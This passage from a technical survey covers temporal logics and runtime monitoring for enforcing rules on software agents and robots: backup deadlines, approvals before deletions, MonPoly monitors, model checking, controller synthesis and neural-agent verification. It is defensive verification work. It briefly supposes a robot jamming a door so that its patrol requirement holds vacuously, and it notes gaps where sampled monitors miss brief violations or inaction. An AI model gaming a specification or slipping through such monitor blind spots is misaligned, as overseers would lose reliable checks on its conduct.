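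The machine's sequence takes eight days and the week takes seven. Akinkunmi's theory contains a theorem that the joint pattern repeats after the least common multiple of the two lengths, which is 56 days. These contain seven maintenance periods. If the machine starts on a Monday, which is day 1, they fall as follows:

| Maintenance period | Days | Weekdays | Includes a Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
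| 1 | 6–8 | Saturday to Monday | no |
| 2 | 14–16 | Sunday to Tuesday | no |
| 3 | 22–24 | Monday to Wednesday | yes |
| 4 | 30–32 | Tuesday to Thursday | yes |
| 5 | 38–40 | Wednesday to Friday | yes |
| 6 | 46–48 | Thursday to Saturday | no |
| 7 | 54–56 | Friday to Sunday | no |

Day 57 is a Monday on which the machine starts work, and everything begins again. (Akinkunmi's own text miscounts here. It has the three periods after the third all include a Wednesday, but the sixth doesn't.)

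Starting on another weekday wouldn't help. Each maintenance period begins one weekday later than the one before, so over 56 days maintenance begins once on every day of the week. The periods that begin on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all include a Wednesday. Shortening the work phase to four days would solve the problem, because the machine's sequence would then take exactly a week. With a Monday start, maintenance would always run from Friday to Sunday.

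The general solution works the same way as the table. Akinkunmi proves that all cycles are identical, so it is enough to lay out one cycle and check it for an overlap. His estimate of the running time looks too low, however. He gives it as the product of the numbers of phases, which is 7 × 2 = 14 here, but laying out the cycle means going through 56 weekdays and 14 machine phases. Even with only two phases in each sequence, a cycle can be arbitrarily long, because the least common multiple of the durations can be arbitrarily large.

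The theorem also requires every phase to have a fixed duration, though not necessarily a whole number of hours. Periods of 12 and 13.5 hours, for example, become 120 and 135 tenths of an hour, so the pattern repeats after 1,080 tenths, or 108 hours. But a forging process that takes between three and four hours has no exact cycle, nor does a backup that takes longer as the database grows. For such cases, Akinkunmi proposes preventing the overlap while the system is running instead of predicting it. When one of the two phases begins, the system disables the other. If both are about to begin at the same time, the system halts and waits for outside intervention.

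### The cost of a general interval logic

Joseph Halpern and Yoav Shoham developed a modal logic, usually known as HS, in which a formula is true or false over an interval and the operators lead from one interval to another. In Konur's notation, ⟨B⟩φ is true over an interval if φ is true over some shorter interval with the same beginning, and ⟨E⟩φ if φ is true over some shorter interval with the same end. Combining them reaches the inside of an interval, so

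backup → ¬⟨B⟩⟨E⟩ delete,

required over every interval, forbids any deletion during a backup.

HS is undecidable over practically every kind of time that people want to use, including discrete and dense time. Over the natural numbers, there is not even a complete set of axioms from which a computer could derive all the valid formulas, those that are true whatever happens. The difficulty arises because a proposition in HS has a truth value for each interval, whereas in LTL it has one for each step. Over 1,000 steps, that makes 499,500 values instead of 1,000. These values form a two-dimensional table, which a formula can use to describe the whole computation of a Turing machine. An algorithm that decided HS would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever halts, which is impossible.

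Researchers have recovered decidability by removing operators. Konur lists two main families:

- Neighbourhood logics keep only the operators for intervals that meet the current one at its beginning or end. Over the integers, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time even for a machine that always guesses right. These logics can require a backup to follow a deletion job, but they cannot look inside the backup.
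- Subinterval logics look only inside the current interval. Over dense time, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL. They can forbid a deletion during a backup but cannot require anything to come after it.

Undecidability applies to reasoning about all possible runs. A program can still check an HS formula on a finished log, because a finite log has finitely many intervals. Undecidability also does not affect the factory problem, where both schedules are known and only their overlap has to be worked out.

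### When start and end events are enough

Each of Allen's relations compares only beginnings and ends. If the log records these as separate events, ordinary LTL can express the relations, provided that the agent makes only one backup at a time. Galton (1994), in *Instantaneous Events*, describes events of this kind as transitions, which one can identify by the states immediately before and after them. Let "start" and "end" be the transitions of a backup. Then:

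- G(start → F end) requires that a backup eventually end after every start.
- GF end requires the agent to keep completing backups.
- G(delete → ¬(¬end S start)) forbids deletions while a backup is running.
- G(delete → F(start ∧ F end)) requires a complete backup that starts after the deletion.

Under the last formula, the backup that ends at 1:40 doesn't count for the deletion at 1:20, because it had already started. If backups can crash, the log needs a third event, "abort", and "¬end" in the third formula becomes "¬(end ∨ abort)". Otherwise a crashed backup would block deletions until another backup ended. Limits on how long a backup may take also require clock times.

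The method fails when events of the same type overlap. Suppose the agent backs up two databases and the log records start, start, end, end. The backup that started first may have ended first or second. These cases have different intervals, but the same log. Adding a job number to each log entry is usually the easiest solution. In Galton's example, flights by one aircraft never overlap, but flights in general do.

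The benefits of intervals more clearly outweigh their drawbacks in planning, where a program has to fit long activities around one another, and for requirements about a stretch of time as a whole. Duration Calculus, for example, is an interval logic that can add up how long a state lasts. Konur gives the example of a requirement that a gas burner leak for at most one-twentieth of any interval lasting at least a minute. A company could similarly limit how long backups lock its database. Start and end events alone cannot express such a limit, because it depends on the sum of many separate durations. Duration Calculus is undecidable, although it too has decidable fragments.

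## Should a rule refer to the order of events or to clock time?

Under the strict deletion rule, G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)), each approval covers only one deletion, but the approval may be a year old. If the rule instead makes an approval valid for 24 hours, the agent can use it for any number of deletions in that time. Recurring duties often need a time limit too, because GF backup allows gaps of any length between backups.

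### Time bounds on the operators

Prior had already added numbers to tense logic. In his metric version, P(n) φ means φ was true exactly n units of time ago, and F(n) φ means φ will be true n units from now. The ordinary "it was the case that φ" then means P(n) φ is true for some n.

Most rules allow a range of delays rather than one exact delay. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL, so that F[0,24] backup means "a backup within 24 hours". An MTL formula is true or false of a timed trace, which is a sequence of events with increasing timestamps. In an infinite trace, the timestamps must also grow without bound, so only finitely many events can happen in any finite period.

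There are two ways to define the bounded operators:

- In the event-based reading, φ U_I ψ is true at a step *i* if ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, the time between the two steps lies in the interval I, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to, but not including, *j*.
- In the time-based reading, φ U_I ψ is true at a moment *t* if ψ is true at some moment *t′* ≥ *t*, the difference *t′* − *t* lies in I, and φ is true at every moment from *t* up to, but not including, *t′*.

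F_I, G_I and the past-time operators O_I, H_I and S_I follow the same pattern as in LTL. A square bracket includes the endpoint of an interval and a round one excludes it, so a backup that happens now does not satisfy F(0,24] backup. In the time-based reading, an event is true only at its own timestamp, while a state stays true until something changes it.

A deadline turns the liveness property G(delete → F backup) into a safety property, such as G(delete → F[0,3] backup). Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2018) point out in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* that this requires time to advance without bound. Suppose a trace could contain deletions at hours 0, 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on forever, with no backup. The trace would violate the rule without ever reaching hour 3, so after each event a backup could still arrive in time.

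### A backup at least every 24 hours

Suppose the maintenance agent makes backups at hours 0, 20 and 70 and does nothing else. The 50-hour gap breaks a rule that requires a backup at least every 24 hours. The obvious formula for this rule is G F[0,24] backup, which requires that, at all times, there is a backup within the next 24 hours.

In the time-based reading, the formula is false, as it should be, because the part after G is false at every moment after hour 20 and before hour 46. At hour 21, for example, the next backup is 49 hours away.

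In the event-based reading, the same formula is true because it is checked only at hours 0, 20 and 70. A backup happens at each of those hours, and that backup itself satisfies F[0,24] backup. The backward-looking version, G O[0,24] backup, is true for the same reason. If the agent had also sent a request at hour 45, both formulas would have been false, because hour 45 is 25 hours from the nearest backup on either side. The result therefore depends on whether the agent did something unrelated to backups during the gap.

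A better event-based formula compares each backup with the one before it:

G(backup → (O(0,24] backup ∨ ¬Y O backup)).

The formula requires every backup except the first to come at most 24 hours after an earlier one. It is false at the hour-70 backup, whatever else the log contains, but the deadline had passed 26 hours earlier, at hour 44. If the agent had crashed at hour 21 and never made another backup, the log would have contained no event at which the formula could be false.

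This is a particular problem for recurring duties, because an agent breaks them by doing nothing, which produces no event, whereas breaking a prohibition does produce one. An event-based formula can even be true because nothing happened. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) gives the extreme example G[1,1] false, which requires a contradiction to hold exactly one time unit from now. In the event-based reading, it is true at any event with no other event exactly one unit later. In the time-based reading, it is never true, because there is always a moment one unit later.

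The usual remedy is to add clock ticks to the log as events. With a tick every hour, G O[0,24] backup becomes false at hour 45, the first tick after the deadline. The ticks must come from something other than the agent, since a crashed agent would stop sending them.

A monitor that checks the rule only at hourly ticks can miss a gap slightly longer than 24 hours. Suppose the agent makes backups at hours 20.5 and 44.75, a gap of 24 hours and 15 minutes. The last backup is 23.5 hours old at the tick at hour 44 and 15 minutes old at the tick at hour 45, so the monitor detects no violation. Shortening the formula's window to 23 hours ensures that the monitor catches every gap of more than 24 hours. Any such gap contains a tick more than 23 and at most 24 hours after the last backup, and the shortened formula is false at that tick. However, the monitor will also report some gaps of between 23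 and 24 hours, which are allowed.

### What happens between samples

A monitor that checks only at fixed clock times has the opposite problem, because it can miss anything that begins and ends between two checks. Suppose it checks every ten minutes whether the backups are encrypted. If encryption is off from 1:02 to 1:07, the checks at 1:00 and 1:10 both pass, and G encrypted appears to be true. An instantaneous event, such as a deletion, is even easier to miss.

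Sampling also makes durations uncertain. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) gives the example of a guarantee that a robot never lifts a heavy object for more than ten seconds, since this could overload its arm. If a monitor takes a sample every ten seconds and the robot lifts an object from second 1 to second 12, only the sample at second 10 shows the lift, and a one-second lift could leave the same record.

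More frequent sampling reduces these errors but does not remove them. Logging changes as events is usually better, because turning encryption off and on again then leaves two entries, however brief the interruption. If the monitor has to use samples, it can read a running total instead of a current state. For example, if a deletion counter goes from 7 to 9 between two samples, the monitor can tell that two deletions occurred, but not exactly when.

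### Measuring how close a rule came to failing

Some requirements concern quantities, such as free storage space or the age of the last backup. In signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, the basic statements are inequalities about such quantities, called signals, which have a value at every moment. STL uses the temporal operators of MTL in the time-based reading.

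STL formulas also have a numerical margin of satisfaction, usually called robustness. It is computed from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For "x > c", the margin at time *t* is x(*t*) − c.
- For ¬φ, it is the margin of φ with the sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two margins, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G_I φ, it is the lowest margin of φ over the interval, and for F_I φ the highest.

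The formula is true if the margin is positive and false if it is negative. If "age" is the number of hours since the last backup, the requirement G(24 − age > 0) has a margin of +1 for an agent that makes a backup every 23 hours. For the agent with backups at hours 0, 20 and 70, the margin is −26, because the age rises to 50 hours just before the backup at hour 70. A company can also watch the current value of 24 − age and raise an alarm when only two hours remain.

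The margin can compensate for the gaps between samples if the signal changes slowly. Suppose the backup server must always have more than 100 gigabytes free, a monitor checks every ten minutes, and the free space never changes by more than 2 gigabytes a minute. Every moment between two samples is within five minutes of one of them, so the free space at that moment is within 10 gigabytes of a sampled value. If every sampled value is above 110 gigabytes, the free space also stayed above 100 gigabytes between samples.

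If a formula combines the two requirements above with "and", its margin is the smaller of a number of hours and a number of gigabytes, so changing hours to minutes can change which one determines the result. The margin of G reflects only the worst moment, so an agent that was an hour late once and an agent that was an hour late thirty times both get −1. The deletion rule gains little from a margin because an approval either happened or did not.

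### What the two readings can express

The time-based reading is more expressive. For example, the formula F F[24,24] backup means that at some point a backup is exactly 24 hours away. If a log has a request at hour 0 and a backup at hour 30, the formula is true in the time-based reading, because the backup is 24 hours away at hour 6. It is false in the event-based reading, because no event happened at hour 6. Ho and colleagues use a similar example and show how a time-based formula can imitate the event-based reading. They add a proposition that is true whenever no event is happening, and the formula uses it to exclude those moments. Deepak D'Souza and Pavithra Prabhakar proved that time-based formulas cannot, in general, be translated into event-based ones.

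The difference between the two readings comes from MTL's operators, not the log. First-order logic, extended with a way to compare distances in time, is equally expressive in both readings. Ho and colleagues therefore add more general versions of "until" and "since" to MTL. These make it as expressive as this first-order logic in the event-based reading, if MTL's time bounds can be fractions.

*Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) says that the weaker operators of event-based models may be a shortcoming, but that these models are easier to analyse by algorithm.

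### The cost of exact deadlines

Time bounds also make it harder to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. In the table, timestamps can be any real numbers, except where it mentions whole numbers.

| Logic and reading | Is satisfiability decidable? |
|---|---|
| MTL, time-based | no |
| MTL, event-based, infinite traces | no |
| MTL with past-time operators, event-based | no |
| MTL without past-time operators, event-based, finite traces | yes, but the cost is not primitive recursive |
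| MTL, timestamps in whole numbers | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| MITL | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |

The undecidability comes from formulas that require one event exactly one time unit, say an hour, after another. In real-valued time, any number of events can occur within an hour, so a formula can describe the whole memory of a Turing machine as a sequence of events in one hour. The formula can then require matching events exactly one hour later, which copies the memory into the next hour, apart from the changes the machine makes in one step. A trace that satisfies the formula therefore records a complete computation. The interval logic HS is undecidable for the same reason.

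Ouaknine and Worrell showed in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* that, in the event-based reading, satisfiability over finite traces is decidable even with exact distances. Researchers had claimed that exact distances make a logic undecidable in both readings. In the event-based reading, a formula can require every event to have a copy one hour later, but it cannot exclude additional events that are not copies of anything. Detecting such an event would mean evaluating the formula one hour before it, when there may be no event. The formula therefore describes only a faulty machine, whose memory may acquire extra symbols at any time, and problems about such machines are easier. Past-time operators remove this advantage because a formula that uses them can be evaluated at the additional event and exclude it if nothing happened an hour earlier.

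Decidability means little here in practice, because a running time that is not primitive recursive eventually exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. For infinite traces, Ouaknine and Worrell also showed that an algorithm can decide whether every run of a system with finitely many states and clocks satisfies a formula in a safety fragment of MTL. This fragment includes deadlines such as G(delete → F[0,24] backup).

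Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger instead proposed metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids single-point intervals. It allows F[23,25] backup but not F[24,24] backup. The restriction makes almost no practical difference to a company, because no agent finishes a backup exactly 24 hours after the last one.

The row about whole numbers is also relevant to logs, because computers record timestamps in whole multiples of some smallest unit, such as a millisecond. As with HS, a program can still check a finished log despite the undecidability.

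A monitor needs different resources because it also has to store timestamps. To check O[0,24] backup, it only needs the time of the latest backup. To check O[24,24] approve, an approval exactly 24 hours ago, it has to store the time of every approval from the past 24 hours. The memory needed for this is unbounded unless there is a limit on how many events can happen in an hour. Ho and colleagues note that researchers therefore often assume such a limit.

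David Basin, Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu compared monitoring algorithms for the two readings in 2011. An event-based monitor calculates whether each part of the formula is true at each event, while a time-based monitor has to calculate the intervals over which each part is true. For example, if backups happen at hours 0, 20 and 70, O[0,24] backup ("there was a backup in the last 24 hours") becomes false after hour 44, although no event happens then.

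### Twice within one day

Suppose the company wants at least two backups in any 24-hour period. An agent that makes a backup every 16 hours violates this rule. Shortly after a backup, the next two are almost 16 and almost 32 hours away, so only one falls within the next 24 hours. The statement "at least two backups in the next 24 hours" is false during the first 8 hours after each backup and true during the remaining 8.

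Hirshfeld and Rabinovich used this schedule to prove that MITL cannot express "twice within one time unit", where the unit is a day. They use four operators, "until", "since", "within the next unit" and "within the last unit", which together can express exactly what MITL can. On this schedule, every formula built from these operators eventually becomes equivalent to one of four trivial statements: "true", "false", "a backup is happening now" and "no backup is happening now".

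The proof checks each operator in turn. The most important is "φ within the next day". When φ is one of the four trivial statements, this formula is always false if φ is "false" and always true otherwise, because every 24-hour period contains both a backup and moments without one. The other operators also turn trivial statements into trivial ones, so every formula in the logic is equivalent to one of the four. None of them distinguishes the first 8 hours after a backup from the following 8, so no formula can express the rule.

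The result depends on the smallest unit the formula can mention. If MTL may also use half-days, the statement becomes expressible. In hours, it is a disjunction of three cases:

- F[0,12) backup ∧ F[12,24] backup
- F[0,12](backup ∧ F(0,12] backup)
- F[0,12](F[0,12) backup ∧ F[12,12] backup)

The first formula covers one backup in each half of the day, and the second covers two in the first half. If both backups are in the second half, the third formula is true 12 hours before the later one.

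Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell (2012), in *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic*, proved more generally that MTL over the real line with fractions as time bounds can express everything first-order logic can express with the same fractions. Hunter (2012), in *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?*, determined exactly which sets of time bounds suffice, and showed that adding the counting operators also restores the full expressive power.

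The three-part formula fails in the event-based reading. For example, if a log has a request at hour 0 and backups at hours 14 and 22, the formula is false at the request even though there are two backups within 24 hours. There are no backups in the first half of the day, so only the third case could be true, and it would have to be true at hour 10, when no event happened.

A monitor can still count recent backups by keeping their timestamps in a list and removing those more than 24 hours old. Some specification languages for monitors therefore have a separate counting operator.

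### Three timed rules for agents

Timed rules about agents usually also have to refer to data. If a user consents to the export of one file, the agent should not be able to export another. MTL would need separate propositions for every file. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and quantifiers, so a company can write

G ∀r (delete(r) → O[0,24] approve(r)),

which requires a recent approval for the same record r. The monitor MonPoly takes the negated condition, delete(r) ∧ ¬O[0,24] approve(r), and reports each record that meets it. The first half is essential. On its own, ¬O[0,24] approve(r) would be true of infinitely many possible record names, which the monitor could never list.

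In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on three timed rules for agents that use software tools or control devices. The rules allow an agent to export data only with recent consent, operate a device at most twice within 6 hours, and execute an action only with recent authorisation. Their log for the third rule records the authorisation as "request".

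| Rule | Condition for a violation | Log, in hours | Violation reported at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent under 24 hours old | export(o) ∧ ¬O[0,24] consent(o) | 0 consent, 12 export, 48 export, 50 consent, 60 export | 48 |
| Fewer than three actuations in 6 hours | three or more different actuations of the same device within O[0,6] | actuations at 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40 | 5 |
| Authorisation under 8 hours old | execute(x) ∧ ¬O[0,8] request(x) | 0 request, 6 execute, 40 execute, 44 request, 48 execute | 40 |

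In the consent log, the exports at hours 12, 48 and 60 are identical actions. The first and last are allowed because they come 12 hours after the original consent and 10 hours after the renewed consent. The export at hour 48 is not allowed because the only consent at that point is 48 hours old. An order rule such as G(export → O consent) would allow all three.

The formulas differ slightly from their descriptions. Kekatos and colleagues require consent "less than 24 h old", but the formula's closed interval [0,24] also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old. Their summary describes the permitted actuations as more than 6 hours apart, but those at hours 30 and 33 are 3 hours apart. MonPoly correctly does not report these, because the rule allows two actuations within 6 hours.

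The rate limit works only if each actuation has its own number, because MonPoly counts the distinct numbers in the window. Two actuations with the same number would count as one. The condition also does not mention the current event, so if the log had contained any other event at hour 6, the monitor would have reported the same three actuations again.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs themselves because the three collections of recorded agent runs they used to measure detection have no real timestamps. The logs show that the formulas distinguish identical actions by elapsed time, but not how often agents break such rules. All three rules are prohibitions, which an agent can break only by acting. The event-based reading therefore suits them, but they don't test whether a monitor notices a missed backup.

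### Combining order and time

The company can require that each approval cover only one deletion and also expire after 24 hours. It is tempting to add the time bound to the strict rule:

G(delete → Y(¬delete S[0,24] approve)).

This formula measures the 24 hours from the wrong event. Suppose the log contains an approval at hour 0, a backup at hour 1 and a deletion at hour 30. The operator Y moves the evaluation to the previous event, the backup at hour 1. At that point the approval is only one hour old, so the formula permits a deletion with a 30-hour-old approval. The correct version states the two requirements separately:

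G(delete → (O[0,24] approve ∧ Y(¬delete S approve))).

Clock rules also require reliable timestamps. If a server logs in local time and the clocks go back an hour in autumn, an approval marked 2:50 can precede a deletion marked 2:10. This doesn't affect a rule about order, as long as the log keeps the events in sequence.

The last column of the table gives the moments at which a monitor should evaluate each rule.

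| Duty | Kind of rule | Formula | When to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new approval for each deletion | order | G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)) | at events |
| Backups never stop, with no deadline | order | GF backup | at events |
| An approval for the same record, at most 24 hours old | clock, with data | G ∀r (delete(r) → O[0,24] approve(r)) | at events |
| At most two actuations in 6 hours | clock, with counting | fewer than three within O[0,6] | at events |
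| A backup at least every 24 hours | clock | G O[0,24] backup | at all times, or at events and independent clock ticks |
| No heavy lift of more than 10 seconds | clock | G ¬G[0,10] lifting | at all times, using logged starts and ends |
| Free storage always above 100 gigabytes | quantity | G(space > 100) | at samples, with a safety margin |

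## How can recurring behaviour be guaranteed before an agent runs?

GF backup is true only if the agent keeps making backups forever, so no amount of testing can establish it. Model checking can, if the agent has a model, which is a finite set of states and a list of the possible transitions between them. A program searches the model for a trace that violates the formula. If it finds none, the formula is true of every trace of the model.

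### Model checking on four states

Suppose the maintenance agent has this model, and starts in the idle state:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| idle | backing up, waiting |
| backing up | idle |
| waiting (for an approval) | waiting, deleting |
| deleting | backing up |

The proposition "backup" is true only in the state "backing up".

The model checker first negates the formula to get FG ¬backup. It then searches for a trace on which backups permanently stop.

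It then translates FG ¬backup into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite traces. Such an automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here:

- A ("anything may happen") is the initial state. The automaton can stay in A at any step, and at a step without a backup it can also move to N.
- N ("no more backups") is the accepting state. The automaton stays in N as long as no backup occurs. At a backup it has no possible move, and the run fails.

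The automaton nondeterministically chooses a point after which it treats the last backup as having passed. Choosing too early in one run doesn't make the automaton wrongly reject the trace, because another run on the same trace chooses a later point.

Next, the program combines the model and the automaton into a product, whose states each pair a model state with an automaton state. At each step, the automaton reads the state that the model is leaving, and both move to their next states.

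| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| idle, A | backing up, A; waiting, A; backing up, N; waiting, N |
| backing up, A | idle, A |
| waiting, A | waiting, A; deleting, A; waiting, N; deleting, N |
| deleting, A | backing up, A; backing up, N |
| waiting, N | waiting, N; deleting, N |
| deleting, N | backing up, N |
| backing up, N | none |

The eighth pair, (idle, N), is missing because no path from the start leads to it.

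Finally, the program searches for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting pair. The only one is the step from (waiting, N) back to itself. It gives the trace idle, (waiting)^ω, in which the agent asks for an approval and waits forever. The trace is a finite lead-in, "idle", followed by a loop, "waiting". Every finite model that violates an LTL formula has a counterexample of this form, because an infinite accepting path through finitely many pairs must visit some accepting pair twice, and the part between the two visits can repeat forever.

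### Removing an unrealistic counterexample

The company may reply that its supervisor always answers eventually. It can add this as a fairness assumption and check GF ¬waiting → GF backup instead. A counterexample now needs a cycle that contains both an accepting pair and a state other than "waiting". The old loop contains only "waiting", and no other cycle reaches N, so the model satisfies the formula.

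If we change one transition so that the agent returns to "idle" after a deletion instead of making a backup, the model checker finds a new counterexample, (idle, waiting, deleting)^ω. The supervisor answers every request on this trace, so the assumption doesn't exclude it. An additional assumption that an idle agent eventually chooses to make a backup would exclude it. But that is almost the property the company wanted to prove, and unlike the assumption about the supervisor, it would hide a fault in the agent.

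The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which grows linearly with the model but can grow exponentially with the formula. In the general translation, each state of the automaton stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, F backup is true if there is a backup now or F backup is true at the next step, and the acceptance condition excludes runs that postpone the backup forever. A formula with n subformulas has up to 2^n such sets. Model checking is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, as is satisfiability.

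Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model tends to limit what can be checked. A model with ten yes-or-no variables can have 1,024 states, one with thirty can have more than a billion, and each additional agent multiplies the number.

### Computing the controller from the formula

Synthesis starts from the formula alone and computes a controller that satisfies it. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment moves and the controller responds. The controller wins if the trace satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. For LTL in general, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

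A restricted form called GR(1), for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", is much cheaper and still covers recurring duties. Its central part is

(GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (GF s₁ ∧ … ∧ GF sₙ),

which means that if the environment does each of its parts infinitely often, the agent does each of its own parts infinitely often. Further rules can restrict the individual moves of both sides.

Take a robot that has to patrol a hall and an office, with a door between them that it cannot open. No controller can guarantee GF hall ∧ GF office, because the door may stay shut. The GR(1) version is GF open → (GF hall ∧ GF office). The algorithm determines, for each room, the states from which the robot can either get there or show that the environment has failed:

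1. For the office, a robot in the hall with the door open can walk through.
2. If the door is closed, the robot waits in front of it. Either the door opens at some point, which leads to the first case, or it stays closed forever and the assumption is false.
3. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so every combination of room and door position is a winning one. If some had dropped out, the algorithm would have repeated the calculation without them, since there is no use in reaching the office at a point from which the robot can no longer return.

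The finished controller needs one bit of memory to record which room comes next. With n rooms, it may need n copies of the state space, one for each destination.

If the robot could jam the door shut, it could satisfy the formula without patrolling, because the assumption GF open would be false. Assumptions are therefore safer if they concern things the agent cannot influence.

*Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018) computes controllers for rescue robots from rules such as "each location in the search area is visited repeatedly". The map is a graph, and a controller that satisfies this rule exists only if every location can be reached from every other. A robot that can drop down a ledge but not climb back up, for example, cannot patrol both levels. The map also has to be accurate and stay the same while the robots run,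 which may not hold in a burning building, where staircases can collapse.

For a suitable class of specifications, synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. Wiltsche suggests that this may be fast enough to compute a new controller during an operation, for instance after someone attaches a new sensor. The main drawback is that synthesized controllers tend to be larger than hand-written ones. The general problem is undecidable for several robots that each need their own controller. Wiltsche avoids this undecidability by fixing a communication protocol in advance and excluding negotiations between the robots.

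### Programs with beliefs and goals

Unlike a patrol controller, which reacts directly to its sensors, many agent programs choose actions by consulting explicit beliefs and goals, so a proof about them has to take both into account. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes GOAL, a programming language by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues that gives an agent one database for beliefs and another for goals. A goal specifies a state to reach rather than a list of actions, and an agent cannot have a goal it believes it has already achieved.

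This rule suits one-off tasks but makes recurring duties awkward to program. Suppose the agent has the goal "fresh", meaning that a recent backup exists. After a successful backup, it adds "fresh" to its beliefs and loses the goal, so it has no reason to make another backup. To get a second one, the programmer has to make the agent delete the belief, say every night, and only then adopt the goal again, because the agent cannot have the goal while it holds the belief.

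De Boer and colleagues provide a proof theory for GOAL and use it to prove an example program correct. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed a model checker that executes an agent program through all the choices open to the agent and its environment. Its formulas combine LTL with operators for beliefs and goals. Let Bel fresh mean that the agent believes "fresh". The formula GF Bel fresh is too weak to specify recurring backups, because an agent that backs up once and never gives up the belief satisfies it. Adding GF ¬Bel fresh requires the agent to lose and regain the belief infinitely often. If only the backup action can add the belief, the agent must back up infinitely often.

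Even so, the proof covers only the agent's beliefs. GOAL treats a basic action as an update of the belief base, so if the copying fails silently, the agent still believes that the backup exists. Proving that backups actually exist also requires a model of the storage server.

### Neural networks with memory

A trained neural network has no readable rules, but it is a mathematical function that a verifier can analyse directly. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) developed a method for verifying one or more neural agents with memory that act in an uncertain environment. The basic statements in their formulas are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the angle is at most 6 degrees".

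The method assumes that the agents, their observations and the environment are piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities describe them. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this condition. The test environments involve trigonometric functions, so the researchers replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations. The proofs therefore apply to the approximated environments, and how far they also hold for the original ones depends on the approximation error.

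If a formula covers only a fixed number of steps, verification is decidable. Hosseini and colleagues first calculate a lower and an upper bound for every variable at each step, using the bounds from the step before. This is fast but imprecise. In their small example, the bounds allow an output of up to 3 after three steps, while the true output is always 0. If the bounds don't show whether the formula holds, their program creates an exact encoding of the steps as an optimisation problem, which takes much longer.

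Formulas without a fixed horizon are undecidable in general for these systems, because their states contain real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. Two partial methods remain:

- To refute F φ, the program looks for a path that returns to an earlier state without ever satisfying φ. This is the counterexample loop from model checking, but here the search may go on without finding one.
- To prove G φ, it looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains all the initial ones, that no step can leave, and in which φ is always true.

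In one experiment, an agent had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the program proved this under four different limits on the pole's angle, taking less than 12 seconds for each. For a network with one layer of 32 units, it proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds. That proof also covers the three looser limits, yet separate runs for two of them exceeded the 10,000-second time limit, so running times are evidently hard to predict even for tiny networks.

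The method is faster than earlier ones. Checking the tilt of a simulated lunar lander after five steps took 8,649 seconds with an older method, 78 with a later one and 50 with the new one. Checking it after ten steps took 1,392 seconds with the later method and 396 with the new one.

Recurrence appears only in a bounded form. Two or four agents had to cover a set of landmarks. One formula required that, from each of the next t steps, the first agent reach a landmark within another t steps. The largest t was 9, and the running time grew almost exponentially with t. Such a check is useful, but it covers at most the first 18 steps of the agent's behaviour.

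### Why recurrence is hard to learn

When no model of the environment is available, an agent can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The objective can be to maximise the probability that the trace satisfies an LTL formula. The usual finite-sample guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples this takes may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

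Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "Backups at the first two steps" meets this condition, but F backup, G encrypted and GF backup do not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Adapted to backups, the agent can apply to either of two storage providers. With probability p per attempt, one of them grants permanent access, after which every backup succeeds, while the other locks the agent out for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can try again. An agent that always chooses the right provider satisfies GF backup with probability 1, and one that always chooses the wrong provider never does. Until the agent has seen one of the two outcomes, it can only guess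 which provider is which. Yang and colleagues derive that the number of samples N must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence, this gives at least 161 samples if p is 1/100 and at least 16,094 if p is 1/10,000. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough.

The same construction works for every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For GF backup, a trace can go any length of time without a backup and still be followed by infinitely many. The construction labels the waiting state with this undecided stretch and the outcomes with the two possible continuations. In experiments running existing learning algorithms on the example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell.

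An agent may still learn an excellent policy, but the theorem implies that nobody can certify it after a finite amount of training without knowing more about the environment.

### What has been proved since

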